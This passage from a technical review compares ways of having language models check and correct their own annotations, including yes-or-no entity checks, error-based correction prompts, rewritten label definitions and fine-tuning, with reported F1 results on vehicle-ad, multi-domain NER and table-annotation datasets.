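Korini and Bizer tested a third kind of review, which used definitions of the labels. Review lowered the score in 20 of the 36 total comparisons between a reviewed answer and an unreviewed one with the same kind of help.

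### Yes-or-no checks on named entities

Named entity recognition means finding names and other specific items in a text and labelling them by type. It differs from ordinary classification because a model can invent or miss items as well as mislabel them.

*AutoSpecNER* (Lee, Ventirozos and colleagues, 2026) studied 659 British vehicle advertisements with 15 types of item, such as make, fuel and battery capacity. The model read each advertisement 15 times, once for each type. This makes false positives more likely. The number of seats, for instance, appears only ten times in the dataset, but the model has to look for it in every advertisement.

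In a second prompt, the model then received the advertisement and one item it had extracted, and had to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the item was in the text and had the right type and boundaries. This check covers only extracted items, so it can remove false positives but can't add items the model missed.

The effect on F1 follows from how the score is calculated. If the text contains G real items and the model extracts E, of which C are correct, then

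F1 = 2C / (E + G).

Deleting a wrong item raises F1 because it reduces the number of extracted items (E). Deleting a correct item also reduces the number of correct items (C), so F1 falls overall. A set of deletions therefore raises F1 only if the share of correct items among them is below half the current F1.

Suppose there are 100 real items and the model extracts 100, of which 50 are correct, so F1 is 50%. The check deletes 20 wrong items and two correct ones. Precision rises from 50% to 61.5%, recall falls from 50% to 48%, and F1 rises to 53.9%. A perfect check would delete all 50 wrong items and raise F1 to 66.7%, but the other 50 real items would still be missing.

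Lee and colleagues observed this pattern of higher precision and slightly lower recall in preliminary tests. Weighted F1, which weights each type by its frequency, rose from 0.375 to 0.409 for Mistral-7B and from 0.473 to 0.481 for LLaMA3-8B. Some rarer types gained much more. For battery capacity, LLaMA3-8B's score rose from 0.291 to 0.552.

The check also can't repair an item with the wrong boundaries. If the model extracts "300 miles" where the annotators marked "approximately 300 miles", a "no" removes the faulty item, but the correct one is still missing. A checker can fix such errors or add missing items only if it can rewrite the answer.

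### Error examples and separate correction prompts

In *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) let DeepSeek-V3 add, remove and relabel entities in texts from five fields, including politics, music and science. They gave it 100 labelled sentences per field as demonstrations.

The researchers set five of the 100 sentences aside as demonstrations and had the model annotate the other 95 to find typical errors. They chose six of its mistakes (two invented entities, two missing entities and two wrong types) and four correct answers. A correction prompt showed these ten examples with their corrected versions, along with definitions of the entity types.

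The first answers had an average F1 of 79.4. One general correction prompt raised this to 80.5, and three prompts in sequence, one for each kind of error, raised it to 81.9. Both methods raised F1 in all five fields. The error examples came from the same 100 labelled sentences as the first prompt's demonstrations, so the correction step used no extra labels.

It did use more computation, and the researchers didn't compare it with a vote at this stage. They made that comparison when they used DeepSeek-V3 to label 2,000 more sentences per field and trained a small BERT model on the results. Before training, they revised the half of the labels that DeepSeek-V3 was least confident about.

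| Method for revising the labels | Extra calls per revised sentence | F1 of the trained BERT model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.0 |
| Vote of three | 2 | 83.7 |
| One correction prompt | 1 | 83.8 |
| Three correction prompts | 3 | 84.8 |

A single correction prompt matched the vote with half as many extra calls. Separating the kinds of error added another point but took one more call than the vote.

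Most examples in these correction prompts contained mistakes, as in several of the failed experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. The outcomes probably differed partly because a sentence can contain several entities, so the examples show the model changing one part of an answer and keeping the rest. A single label can only be corrected by replacing the whole answer. Zhang and colleagues also described the kinds of error and used a much larger model, which may also have contributed, but no experiment separates these factors.

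### Other uses for the same labels

Error examples and tips both depend on labelled data, which could also be used as demonstrations or for training. Korini and Bizer's results on SOTAB V2 allow a comparison of these uses. The training set had 698 tables, and a further 199 were available for finding errors.

| Use of the labelled tables | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 80.9 |
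| None, but with a reviewer | 53.6 | 81.6 |
| Five similar tables as demonstrations | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| Definitions rewritten after errors | 59.8 | 85.4 |
| Selected tips for a reviewer | 53.0 | 87.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 80.7 | 87.8 |
| Fine-tuning and rewritten definitions | 81.3 | 91.8 |

A reviewer with tips came within a point of fine-tuning for GPT-4o without changing the model's parameters, but fine-tuning was far better than any prompting method for Llama.

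GPT-4o wrote a definition of each label from three examples, then rewrote it after being shown the columns that models had mislabelled using it. Korini and Bizer report that this revision produced an average gain of 3.9 points in ten of 12 cases and 3.1 points across all 12. The rewritten definitions go into the first prompt, so feedback about past errors can help without a second attempt.

On the vehicle advertisements, a small fine-tuned model, DeBERTa, reached a micro-F1 of 90.1. The best language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored 77.8 with two demonstrations per type and the yes-or-no check. DeBERTa had an advantage because it was trained on about 70% of the advertisements. The language models did better on some very rare types. For example, DeBERTa and the other fine-tuned models found none of the six seat counts in the test set, while Gemma 3 scored 0.75 on that type.

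### The pattern and its exceptions

These studies mostly agree with the relation extraction result that reviewing an answer helps more when the review draws on labelled errors from the same task. They provide less support for the idea that the model has to receive this information as feedback on a first answer, because rewritten definitions helped in the first prompt and fine-tuning needed no second answer.

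Relation extraction is the clearest exception to the poor record of self-criticism. In the expert annotation study, Self-Refine raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on relations in financial documents from 59.0% with a direct prompt to 64.5%, and voting raised it to 65.0%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning alone raised it to 62.5%, so more than half of Self-Refine's gain may have come from the added reasoning. GPT-4o started at 67.5% and lost one percentage point with Self-Refine.

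Corrective demonstrations generally failed to help, but DBpedia was an exception. When half of the demonstrations contained mistakes, the corrective prompt raised the scores of three of the four models, with the largest gain, 7.3 points, for Qwen2.5-7B. Eight demonstrations can't cover DBpedia's 14 labels, so the added wrong predictions may have shown the models labels that were missing from the ordinary prompt. The gain disappeared when every demonstration contained a mistake.

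Information from labelled errors can also lower performance. On WikiTURL, Llama-3.1-70B had an F1 of 57.3 without definitions and 49.3 with the rewritten ones. Korini and Bizer gave the Llama models only the ten definitions most similar to each table, because including all of them hurt performance in early tests. These ten may often have left out the definition of the correct label, which would have steered the model towards wrong labels.
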